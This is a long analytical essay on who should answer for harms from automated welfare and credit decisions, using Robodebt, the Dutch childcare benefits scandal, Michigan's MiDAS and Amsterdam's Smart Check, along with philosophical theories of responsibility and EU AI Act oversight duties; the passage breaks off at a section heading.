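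Australia has been slower to change the rules for the next program. The royal commission recommended a common legal framework for automated decisions, plain explanations of them and a body to audit them. An information commissioner's review of 23 agencies allowed to automate decisions found only four that publicly disclosed doing so, as IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reported in January 2026. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and review them on request. The House of Representatives was still considering it when a Vietnamese news report, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, described a warning from Australia's Centre for Public Integrity about a tool that sets older people's level of home care and often puts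 it too low. Assessors meet these people but are not allowed to correct the tool's result.

### The Netherlands keeps the caseworker in the dark

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a risk-scoring program and human reviewers. The tax authority paid parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to score applications for the risk that they were wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the program gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but the program gave them no reasons for the scores.

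An official who opened such a file could ask for documents and stop the payments. She knew that the family was a suspect, but not whether the program had flagged it because of its income, hours of childcare or nationality. She therefore did not know what to check, and an experienced colleague would have known little more.

The authority's reading of the law also limited her choices. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority often reclaimed the entire benefit. A couple who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might owe all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019, so before then a caseworker who objected to it as cruel would have been disagreeing with the judges as well as her manager.

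The program was only one source of the harm. In the best-known group of cases, fraud investigators looked into a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, treating every family as a suspect without needing a risk score. It is unclear how many of the other parents came under suspicion because of the program.

As in Australia, warnings reached people who could have acted. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority publicly that August. Managers did not follow Palmen's advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. She later became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents.

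A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in November 2020 and published *Unprecedented Injustice* the following month. It criticised ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament for having wanted tough laws against fraud and the courts for having upheld the repayments. A second inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, reported in February 2024.

The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the election two months later. Also in January, prosecutors announced that they would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and Dutch law does not let them prosecute the state. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for how it had used nationality, and the fine went to the treasury that funds both bodies.

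The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, and many claims for further losses were still open. More than a thousand children of affected parents had gone into care. Some of those families may have had other problems, so the debts may not have caused every placement, but money cannot repair the harm in the cases where they did.

### Michigan puts the caseworker back

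Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The program compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. If the records disagreed, it put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account. Many claimants had found work and no longer looked at these accounts. If no answer came within ten days, the program could find that the claimant had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

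MiDAS could also spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Australia made the same mistake two years later by spreading earnings over fortnights. Even correct earnings figures did not establish fraud, because fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered message shows that anyone meant to cheat.

Claimants' lawyers sued the agency in federal court in 2015, and later that year it stopped letting the program find fraud on its own. A 2017 settlement required a person to take part in every fraud finding. By then the agency had reviewed its old cases and found that the software, acting alone, had made more than 20,000 wrong findings. Estimates put the total number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

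Crootof and colleagues report that even the fraud findings a person had reviewed were wrong almost half the time, so including a caseworker in the process is not enough. If she sees only the mismatch and the missing reply, she has no evidence of intent either. She could phone the claimant if her manager gives her the time and a current number is available.

The agency refunded about US$21 million to people it had wrongly accused. Compensation for other losses took longer. These could include losing a home or going bankrupt after the state seized a claimant's wages. The state argued that claimants could not sue it for damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, because the state had violated their constitutional right to fair procedure. The state agreed that October to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

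That was over eight years after the class action began. Claimants had also sued the agency's contractors in federal court, but the state paid the US$20 million. No official faced criminal charges.

### Testing the explanations

Software bugs explain little of this. The averaging in Australia worked as its designers intended, and Michigan's program found fraud after ten days without a response because someone had decided that it should. Officials chose the Australian method, and people had calculated debts by averaging before there was a program. The name "Robodebt" is a small example of blaming the computer, since it suggests that a robot raised the debts.

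Davies's idea of an accountability sink describes claimants' dealings with front-line staff better than it describes the conduct of senior officials. A woman who rang about her debt reached staff who could not cancel it, and a Dutch official could not tell a mother why the authority suspected her. But in Australia and the Netherlands, senior officials did learn of the problems through lawyers, ombudsmen and at least one compliance officer. They did not act on what they learned, and in two Australian cases officials misled others about it. The accountability sink made it easier for senior officials not to hear from claimants, but it does not excuse those who had received a legal opinion.

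Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly holds up well. There is no good answer to who harmed 433,000 people, but the NACC could identify who misled the officials writing the Cabinet proposal. His warning also holds up, because two acts of deception do not account for the whole of Robodebt. The remaining charge is against the state as an organisation, which some philosophers accept as a responsible agent in its own right, and the state paid in all three places.

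Human oversight failed differently in each case. Australia removed the caseworker's investigation, while the Netherlands kept a caseworker who had been told almost nothing. Michigan removed the human decision and restored it after most of the damage was done, without making sure that people decided well. A law requiring "human review" would have forbidden the first two years of MiDAS and the early form of Robodebt, but it would have allowed the Dutch arrangement.

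None of the inquiries put the main blame on frontline staff, so these cases are not examples of moral crumple zones. This may be partly because caseworkers clearly had so little to do with the decisions. The cases are also a biased sample, since they are known because someone exposed them, and an agency whose staff quietly corrected a bad program would not have prompted an inquiry.

### Amsterdam stops in time

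Amsterdam tried to build a fairer program for selecting which social assistance applications to send to investigators, but abandoned it. City staff made these selections, and the city hoped that the program, called Smart Check, would improve on their decisions. MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative group Lighthouse Reports reported this in June 2025, after the city gave them access to its work.

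Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's earlier claims and assets. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and asked outside experts to examine it. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, still opposed the very idea of scoring applicants for suspicion.

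In early tests the program wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, although nationality was not one of its inputs. The designers reduced the difference by reweighting the training cases. In 2023 the city piloted the program on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than the staff at finding applications that deserved investigation, so the city dropped it.

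The people who caught the problem compared groups of outcomes, using the staff's own decisions as a benchmark, rather than reviewing single applications. An elected alderman, who had the authority to end the project, did so.

Stopping Smart Check also cost Amsterdam less than stopping Robodebt would have cost the Australian government. The city had spent several hundred thousand euros, whereas the Australian government had written Robodebt's expected savings into its budget, so an official who proposed ending it had to explain where the money would come from instead. Amsterdam's decision left applicants with the old screening by staff, who make mistakes of their own. The pilot showed that Smart Check did not improve on that screening, but it did not establish that the staff were fair.

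### Welfare beside credit

A welfare claimant and a borrower can both get a refusal from a program that nobody at the counter understands, but they have quite different options afterward.

| | Credit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| The decider's duty | A lender may refuse anyone it lawfully considers a bad risk, and owes fair treatment rather than a loan | An agency must pay everyone who qualifies, and may reclaim only what the law allows |
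| Notice and reasons | American lenders must give specific reasons, and from November 2026 European consumers can ask for an explanation and a review | Robodebt letters did not explain the debt, and MiDAS put questions in accounts that claimants no longer used |
| The chance to go elsewhere | Another lender, which may use the same score | None for the same benefit |
| The forum | Usually a regulator, a data protection authority or a court, often after one applicant's complaint | A tribunal or ombudsman for one claimant, and a court, parliament or public inquiry for a whole scheme |
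| The remedy | An explanation, a corrected record or a new assessment, and sometimes damages | Arrears, a refund or a cancelled debt, and sometimes compensation years later |

A welfare agency owes a claimant a stronger duty than a bank owes a borrower. If the claimant meets the conditions, she is legally entitled to the money, and a tribunal can order the agency to pay. A borrower who proves that her credit score was wrong is entitled only to have the bank reconsider its decision.

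The claimant had a stronger right but did not receive better notice. Australian welfare debtors were worse off than bank customers in other ways too. In 2016, Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering their debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to put social security recipients "on any different footing from other debtors". It also asked the agency to adopt Australian regulators' guideline for commercial debt collectors.

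Being able to go elsewhere protects borrowers partly because a bank that refuses many applicants who would have repaid can lose the interest to a competitor. This protection is weaker where lenders rely on one agency's score, as in the case where the EU's highest court held that the score itself could count as a decision. A welfare agency, by contrast, loses nothing when it wrongly refuses a claim. Its budget may even look better until somebody appeals, and people who need the money for this month's rent will struggle to spend a year appealing.

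The public forums are more powerful than any that a borrower is likely to have access to. No refused loan applicant has had a former prime minister questioned about the rules behind her refusal. But these forums came only after journalists, lawyers and victims had spent years showing that the errors were not isolated. A claimant who complained alone in 2016 could go to the tribunal, but if she won, the department cancelled only her debt and kept averaging other people's incomes.

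## When an overseer can fairly be held to account

The Australian royal commission had good reason to question Scott Morrison about Robodebt. Although he never calculated anybody's debt, he was the social services minister when officials proposed the scheme, and people who hold certain offices answer for what others do under them. A benefits office might conclude that it can likewise appoint an employee to answer for its software.

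### Ministers and captains

Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, resigned in April 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. An official inquiry later declined to blame the government for Argentina's decision to invade.

Captains are held to an even stricter standard. US Navy regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship as "absolute". In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan while its captain was asleep in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The Navy relieved him of command two months later.

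Someone who wanted to treat a reviewer in this way could argue as follows:

- People can make themselves answerable for things they did not do by accepting a role that carries that duty.
- Accepting the role binds them if they understood the duty and could have refused it.
- The duty is fair if the role also gives them power over what they answer for and rewards them for the risk.
- The reviewer has accepted such a role.
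- Therefore she must answer for the refusals she confirms, including those she could not have known were wrong.

The general premises are plausible, but the one about the reviewer is doubtful. The employee in the benefits office was hired to investigate claims. The office later bought the program and rewrote her duties, and she stayed because she needed the wage. It would be a stretch to say she consented to answer for a programmer's matching rule. The office could be clearer with the next person it hires, though. Ministers don't know which scandals they will face, but they do know that parliament will question them about other people's mistakes, and the office could tell applicants just as plainly what they will have to answer for.

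It is harder to give an overseer power. A minister can send for files, replace officials and stop a program. Under international rules on safety at sea, a shipowner may not prevent a captain from making a decision the captain judges necessary for safety. Such power matters even when nobody could have prevented the particular harm, because much of accountability is finding out what went wrong and changing it. The employee can't order the software company to explain its rule or switch the program off, even briefly.

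Ministers and captains also get status and pay, while the employee earned nothing extra for becoming a reviewer. A pay rise alone would not make it fair to blame the reviewer. If it did, a company could hire somebody to take the blame for everything.

A minister has the right to refuse office or resign, and a captain can refuse to sail into a storm. The employee can resign too, if she can afford to, but that would end her part in refusing claims without helping the claimant. Holding back a doubtful letter until someone shows her the wage record would protect him, but she can rarely do this because her manager can give the letter to a temp.

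The argument therefore fails for an ordinary reviewer. It works better for a senior official, even one who never reviews claims, if she knew what she was accepting, can suspend the program and demand explanations from its provider, and earns a salary that reflects the risk.

### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Champagne and Tonkens want military commanders to accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Maximilian Kiener (2025) objects that blame is a response to fault. If a commander took every care, she can't make herself blameworthy by accepting blame in advance. If she was careless, people can fairly blame her whether or not she accepted it.

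Kiener thinks that people can take on a milder duty to explain what happened, apologise and try to prevent a repeat. He treats taking on this duty as the use of a "normative power", an ability to create a duty by declaring it, as people do when they promise. The philosopher David Owens argues that promises matter partly because they give the other person authority. A friend who has promised to help you move house must do so unless you release her. Kiener thinks people who have suffered harm have a similar interest. They want somebody to owe them an explanation, so that the harm is not treated as just another insurance claim, and they want to decide when they have heard enough.

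Kiener holds that only people who helped to develop or use the system have this power to take responsibility, since an apology from a stranger could be insulting. The power is worth more the closer a person was to the harm and the more her contribution mattered. The employee was very close to the wrong refusal but contributed little to it, while the programmer was further away but wrote the rule.

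Suppose she writes to the claimant, "I confirmed your refusal, I am sorry, and I will find out why it happened." This would be generous, and he might value it more than a letter from the director. But she can keep this promise only if someone shows her the matching rule. If the office lets her make the promise and then tells her nothing, the claimant will have someone to be angry with but no explanation.

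Because taking responsibility is usually optional, everyone involved may decline. Kiener suggests making acceptance of responsibility a condition of certain positions. He considers this fairer than Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, because the office-holder accepts only a duty to answer and nobody may punish her for a harm that was not her fault. This seems right for the director, but the same condition would again give the employee a duty without the power to fulfil it.

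Although a public office owes the claimant an explanation, it still helps if someone volunteers to give it, because he may ring for weeks without finding the person whose job that is. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI brings an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Even if the programmer, the director and the employee each answer for part of the refusal, the claimant gains from having one of them take charge of his case.

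*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion without requiring anyone to declare anything. It draws a comparison with parents who apologise when their child breaks a window. Although they did not break it themselves, they helped to shape the child. The comparison rests on "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins.

An entangled person has reason to take on some of the duties of someone at fault, and others may sometimes demand that she do so. She may also take some of the credit when things go well. Goetze applies this to computing professionals, and also mentions an employee of a polluting company who apologises for damage she had no direct part in. This would cover the employee in the benefits office, but also everybody else who works there, including the director, who chose the program and is at least as entangled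 with it. If only the employee apologises, the claimant may think she was the one at fault.

### What a reviewer needs before anyone can blame her

Blame requires more than membership of an organisation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when an overseer can reliably reduce the risks of a system. They answer that she needs four things:

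- *Causal power*: some action of hers would make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on that action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due.

On their account, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and an effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. An employee who meets the first three conditions but confirms refusals out of spite is responsible and ineffective. One who cares about claimants but sees only a name and a sum of money lacks epistemic access, and so is neither responsible nor effective. Several people can meet the conditions at once, so a reviewer's responsibility does not remove the director's.

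An overseer must have real power to affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. A "refer" button that sends claims to investigators who never read them would be a pseudo-option. The overseer also needs self-control, including the ability to pay attention, which they may lose when the job is so dull that an ordinary person's mind would wander.

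They define epistemic access as *having* sufficient knowledge, which would excuse an employee who didn't bother to open the wage record. The definition should also count what she could reasonably have found out, as the word "access" suggests.

The fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019 shows how much an overseer's accountability depends on what they know. As Chiodo and colleagues recount it, the fire detection system sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working alone. He phoned a guard, as the procedure required, and the guard climbed to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager, who did not pick up. More than half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The employee had a telephone and presumably wanted to save the cathedral, but it would be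 hard to blame him much for the delay, given how little he knew.

Chiodo and colleagues describe a security failure at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025. Two men carried guns into the stadium after its scanners had flagged them for a manual check, and staff never passed a metal detector over them. The staff had the flag and the means to act on it, so it is fair to ask them why they didn't. They may have a decent answer, because staff who get many false alarms learn to wave visitors through.

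An office also influences its reviewers' intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* connects the four conditions with the design of work, and suggests that a motivating job makes fitting intentions more likely. Faas and colleagues concluded that their tutors' lingering doubts about whether their feedback mattered came from a fault in the oversight itself, which no change to the screen could fix. An employee may well stop caring if her office never tells her which refusals were overturned on appeal.

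### Control over the system as well as the reviewer

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven look at the whole system instead of the person watching it, and set two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and effects, and who recognizes that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

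The benefits program fails the tracking condition. The office wants to stop paying people who earn too much, so it has reason to care whose wages a record shows, but the program would make the same match regardless of the date of birth. The program also fails the tracing condition, because the programmer knows the name-matching rule but may never have thought about evictions, while the employee knows what a refusal does to people but has never seen the rule.

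A better matching rule and one well-informed official could satisfy both conditions without any reviewer. Adding a reviewer who always clicks "confirm" would not help satisfy either one. The conditions leave room for dispute about whose reasons are relevant. A director under pressure to save money has a reason to prefer a program that refuses too many people. The program's decisions might closely match that reason, so it matters that the reasons be *moral* ones.

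In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner examines self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records and content moderation on social media. He calls it "quasi-automation" when an organisation puts a person into an otherwise automatic process as a rubber stamp. His criteria for real agency include the time a person has for each decision and her qualifications, support, access to relevant information and authority to change the outcome. He also asks how much liability falls on her if a decision goes wrong.

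The table applies the three accounts to the employee and to a colleague in a redesigned job.

| Account | Employee with forty seconds and a "confirm" button | Trained colleague with five minutes, the wage record and a "refer" button that works |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Lacks power and knowledge, however attentive and well-meaning she is | Meets all four conditions for a mistaken match, unless exhaustion or her manager's targets get in the way |
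| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The program ignores relevant facts, and nobody understands both the rule and its effects | Her referrals let relevant facts count, but somebody must still understand the rule |
| Wagner | Fails on time, information and authority | Passes on all three, though the office must still support her and not leave her with all the liability |

Wagner's list is the easiest for an outsider to check, since an auditor can time a decision and look at the reviewer's screen. Sterz and colleagues come closest to saying whether blame would be fair, because they include the reviewer's state of mind. But their conditions are matters of degree, and they deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. *Don't blame me* suggests that the answer depends on why the organisation wants an overseer, and that limited knowledge matters less if she is there mainly to improve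 performance. That may be true when she is improving a warehouse robot's sorting speed, but limited knowledge matters more in the benefits office, where the decision affects whether someone can pay his rent.

Under all three accounts, a forum may ask the employee what she saw and did. She need only describe it truthfully, and she may be the only witness to the forty seconds. A reprimand implies that she should have done something else, so the office would first have to show that she could have opened the record, had time to read it and could have stopped the letter. The official who accepted the role and can change the rule is the person to question about the program's mistakes as a whole.

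### Stopping the machine, finishing its work or working with it

A reviewer's job may also depend on when the software consults her. Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to describe the software as a machine that follows fixed rules but sometimes pauses to ask a person for an answer it cannot work out itself. They don't assume that the answer is right, or that the person would give the same one tomorrow. They call the question a "real query" if different answers lead to different sets of possible results.

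If the machine makes no real queries to the overseer, she can only let it finish or stop it. Chiodo and colleagues call this *trivial monitoring*. Mathematically, the machine computes a function that does not depend on her. In an *endpoint action*, the machine makes one real query and returns her answer as its result, which corresponds to a many-one reduction. In an *involved interaction*, it can make any number of real queries, and each answer can affect the next query. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

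Their example is a route planner. A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is a trivial monitor. If she picks from several routes, her choice is an endpoint action. If she and the planner settle the time of travel, then the kind of road and then the stops, the interaction is involved. The boundaries can be hard to find in practice. A planner that asks twenty yes-or-no questions could in theory offer all the combinations at the end instead, but no driver could choose from more than a million routes.

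A benefits office employee who can only allow or stop a program's refusal of a claim is a trivial monitor. She would perform an endpoint action if the program gave her the evidence and she chose whether to refuse the claim, reduce the payment or pay in full.

Chiodo and colleagues classify the human oversight of the Uber test car in Tempe as "trivial", although an attentive driver could probably have saved Elaine Herzberg by braking. The word is therefore misleading when deciding whom to hold to account. Their classification ignores a halt because a halted machine produces no result, but when an overseer halts a refusal, a man keeps his rent money. The three types measure how far a person shapes the machine's calculation, which can differ greatly from how far she can change what happens to someone else.

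An overseer's role can also become smaller in practice. Chiodo and colleagues discuss German lenders who received credit scores from SCHUFA and, on paper, made the final decision, an endpoint action. A lender that accepts every applicant above a certain score and rejects everyone below it adds nothing to the calculation, so its role is reduced to trivial monitoring. They argue that SCHUFA could have prevented this with an involved interaction, in which the software asked the lender's staff, for instance, whether an applicant's postcode was relevant. That might have helped, but a tired employee can answer "yes" to every question. They concede that a program might have been able to supply all the answers, so a long list of questions does not prove that a person made up her own mind.

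### Whether better records would settle who did what

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction, but think it obscures which contribution produced the result. With trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, they argue, the person's part is clear because she acts at a known point. But involved interaction is easier to explain than a process that delivers a finished answer, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, and doubt that logs would remove it, because every answer changes the machine's next question and every question changes how the person sees the case.

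Their formal account defines the three types of interaction but does not prove the trade-off, which they argue for in ordinary prose.

Suppose the benefits office installs a program that shows the employee a wage record, labels it a 96 per cent match and asks whether it belongs to the claimant. She answers yes. It asks whether he earned the money in the weeks for which he claimed benefits, and she answers yes. It then asks whether he had a good reason for not reporting it. She answers no, and the office refuses the claim, even though the wages belonged to another man.

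If the office has saved the program and the claim as they were that day, an investigator can rerun the claim with different answers. Three yes-or-no questions give at most eight paths to try. She might find that a "no" to the first question would have led to payment whatever the later answers were. In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the machine is predictable apart from the person's answers, and a log contains those answers. For a program that uses chance or keeps learning, the office would also have to save its random numbers and the exact version. The test would be impossible if a provider replaced the program every month and kept no old copies, but the provider could choose to keep them.

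The investigator can't test whether the employee would have noticed the wrong date of birth if the screen had not shown "96 per cent". Faas and colleagues, drawing on Baum and Laux, distinguish overseers who form their judgement independently of a system from those whose judgement the system partly forms. Answering three questions in a row, each of which assumes the previous answer is right, pushes the employee towards the second kind. The office could show the same record to fifty other reviewers, half of them without the percentage. If far more of those who saw the percentage said yes, it probably misleads people, though this would not prove that it misled her.

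That uncertainty isn't limited to involved interaction. When the employee saw the word "ineligible" and clicked "confirm", nobody could be sure whether the word had swayed her. Chiodo and colleagues find responsibility clearer in such cases because a single click is easy to locate. But the click identifies the person nearest the machine, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making her a scapegoat.

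They have a better case when exchanges are long. An employee may work through thirty questions with a program and find that reversing any one answer still leads to a refusal, but reversing five together does not. No single answer decided the outcome, and there are more than a billion combinations to test. An investigator could sample some of them and learn which answers tended to matter, but she might never be able to determine exactly how much of the result was due to the employee and how much to the program.

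A tribunal can usually assign blame fairly without measuring how much each party contributed. It can ask what the employee knew at each question and what else she could have done, and it can ask the provider how it arrived at 96 per cent. If both were careless, each answers for their own carelessness. The claimant can recover his money from the office, however its staff and supplier later divide responsibility. The trade-off is therefore a much smaller problem for someone who wants an explanation and a fair judgement of the people involved than for someone who wants to measure each contribution.

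However, the log must contain more than answers. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend that people who use AI for important decisions write down their justification in their own words. They also recommend recording, for every action a system carries out, the evidence it used, the signs of uncertainty at the time and the rule that authorised the action. The paper is a perspective piece and reports no trial of these records, so how well they work in a busy office is unknown.

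Time is an obstacle. If the employee spent another minute on each claim writing down her reasons, she would get through 216 claims a day instead of 540. Under pressure she would probably paste in the same sentence every time, which would make the office's file longer but no more informative.

Records can also change the decisions they describe. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer may be more careful if she has to explain her decisions, but may avoid overriding the system if each override requires a report. An office that demands reasons only for overrides would make "confirm" the easy choice. It could also require a sentence for each confirmation and accept the slower pace, or ask for reasons on a random sample of both. Someone outside the director's control should keep the log, since it may contain the warning about shared names that the director decided to ignore.

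## What the law asks of overseers and of the bodies that appoint them

A benefits office may never keep a fuller log or give its reviewers more than forty seconds per claim unless it is required to. Many countries have rules on human oversight, but the requirements differ widely. One way to compare them is to imagine an employee who signs whatever the program proposes, and to ask whether she would satisfy each rule and who would face a penalty if she did not.

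### Forty-one policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight. Only about a third are American, though Crootof and colleagues, who draw on the survey, describe them all that way. Most of the others come from Europe, and the rest from Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South America, Africa and Bahrain. Twenty-three are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten are manuals, court rulings and similar documents about American tools that predict reoffending or child neglect. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and following academic and news coverage, so his totals don't show how common each kind of rule is worldwide.

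Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. (The source gives the number as 19 at one point but lists 20.) Many follow Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, and at least twelve let people ask for human review afterwards.

Fourteen documents emphasize human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency's automated system is likely to have a high impact. Ten of the fourteen are the papers about American risk tools, which developers, agencies and courts defend by pointing out that staff can overrule them.

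The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that an overseer should be able to overrule the program, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information herself.

An employee who confirms every automated decision would satisfy a literal reading of the rules against "solely" automated decisions just by being present. She would also satisfy most of the documents about discretion, which require that she be free to disagree but not that she ever do so. The word "meaningful" should exclude her, but without a definition, her office could dispute its meaning.

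### People who cannot do the job, and officials who escape blame

Green argues that these policies assume people can tell when a program is wrong, an ability most people lack. In the studies he reviews, people judge this poorly, so they often accept bad advice and override good advice. Police in London, for instance, believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can lead people to trust wrong advice more.

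Green mentions the success of the call workers in Allegheny County, but also a study in which wrong advice made experts' judgements worse. Since the call workers had time and information of their own, the evidence shows that overseers usually fail in the conditions organisations give them, not that they must always fail. Green accepts that better design could help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before seeing the program's answer. But he doubts that it could remove the problem, because staff would still have to check software that outperforms them.

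Some rules also make contradictory demands. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that judges have no reason to look at a score that is not allowed to change any sentence. The court could answer that a judge can, in principle, consider a score as she would a colleague's opinion, without letting it decide. But experiments suggest that people shown a risk score give risk more weight than they otherwise would, so a judge may not know how much the score has influenced her.

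Green also objects that oversight rules protect the people who choose the software. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed the investigation rather than the technology, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green doesn't excuse the officers, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put an unreliable tool into use.

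The Detroit case shows how a person in the loop can be useful to her superiors as someone to blame. It does not show that oversight rules cause this, since a police chief might blame a detective even without such a rule. The inquiries into welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands also did not put the main blame on frontline staff. But Green's advice does not depend on how often overseers are blamed. He argues that if officials distrust a program so much that they want staff to correct it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it.

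### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on organisations. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people for public benefits or credit. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it made nobody responsible for the software and its overseer as a whole. The provider had to build the system properly, and the deployer only had to follow the instructions. The final text also gives the deployer duties towards its overseers.

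| | Main duties concerning oversight | Penalty under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (Article 14) | Build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop it safely | A fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support; follow the instructions; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months; suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears dangerous | The same, though each member state decides how far it can fine public bodies |
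| Overseer | None of her own | None |

The overseer may still owe her employer careful work under her contract, and an official may face punishment for misconduct under national law. But the Act doesn't require her to account to the claimant or the regulator. A benefits office could weaken this protection by having her sign a statement that she has checked every claim. The office would then have a reason to discipline her for a failure that its own 40-second target had made almost certain.

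The office's current program probably falls outside the Act. According to the Act's preamble, the definition of AI does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and a programmer wrote the rule that mixes up people with the same name. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside the Act for the same reason.

Suppose the office buys a learning program that the Act does cover. If the screen offers only a "confirm" button, the provider has not built what Article 14 requires. If the screen is adequate but the office allows forty seconds a claim and withholds the wage record, its reviewers probably lack the necessary support. In either case, a reviewer who only signs off on claims would be evidence against an organisation.

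The harder case is a trained employee with enough time, access to the record and a working "refer" button who still confirms everything. Articles 14 and 26 require that she be able to oversee the program, but don't clearly require her to do it. A regulator could point to the office's duty to monitor the system and ask why nobody had questioned a reviewer who confirmed 100,000 refusals in a row. Chiodo and colleagues think that Article 14 takes too simple a view of human involvement, and warn that a person who can only let a machine proceed or stop it may lack the courage to stop it.

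Regulators and courts will not settle this soon, because the duties have been postponed. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It moved the start date for uses such as benefits and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

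### The supervisor's advice

The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) advises deployers to treat a system as if it were making decisions alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. An office could not then count an employee's signature as a safeguard. The Supervisor does not present this advice as an interpretation of the law, so an office faces no penalty for ignoring it.

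The supervisor takes its conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues and adds examples of organisations that did not meet them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they were overworked and had little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors. A regulator applying Article 26 would have to find out whether managers let overseers use their authority.

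Even a reviewer with full legal authority may put savings ahead of fairness if her office rewards them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

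The supervisor recommends training overseers on cases in which the system failed, because seeing failures can reduce automation bias. The benefits office could easily do this with a dozen refusals that claimants had overturned on appeal. When a controller misses an alert, the paper also advises asking why the system produced more alerts than she could manage before asking why she did not act. This is good advice if investigators ask both questions. In Tempe, investigators who looked only at Uber's design would have missed the television show the operator was streaming.

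### Britain tests the involvement

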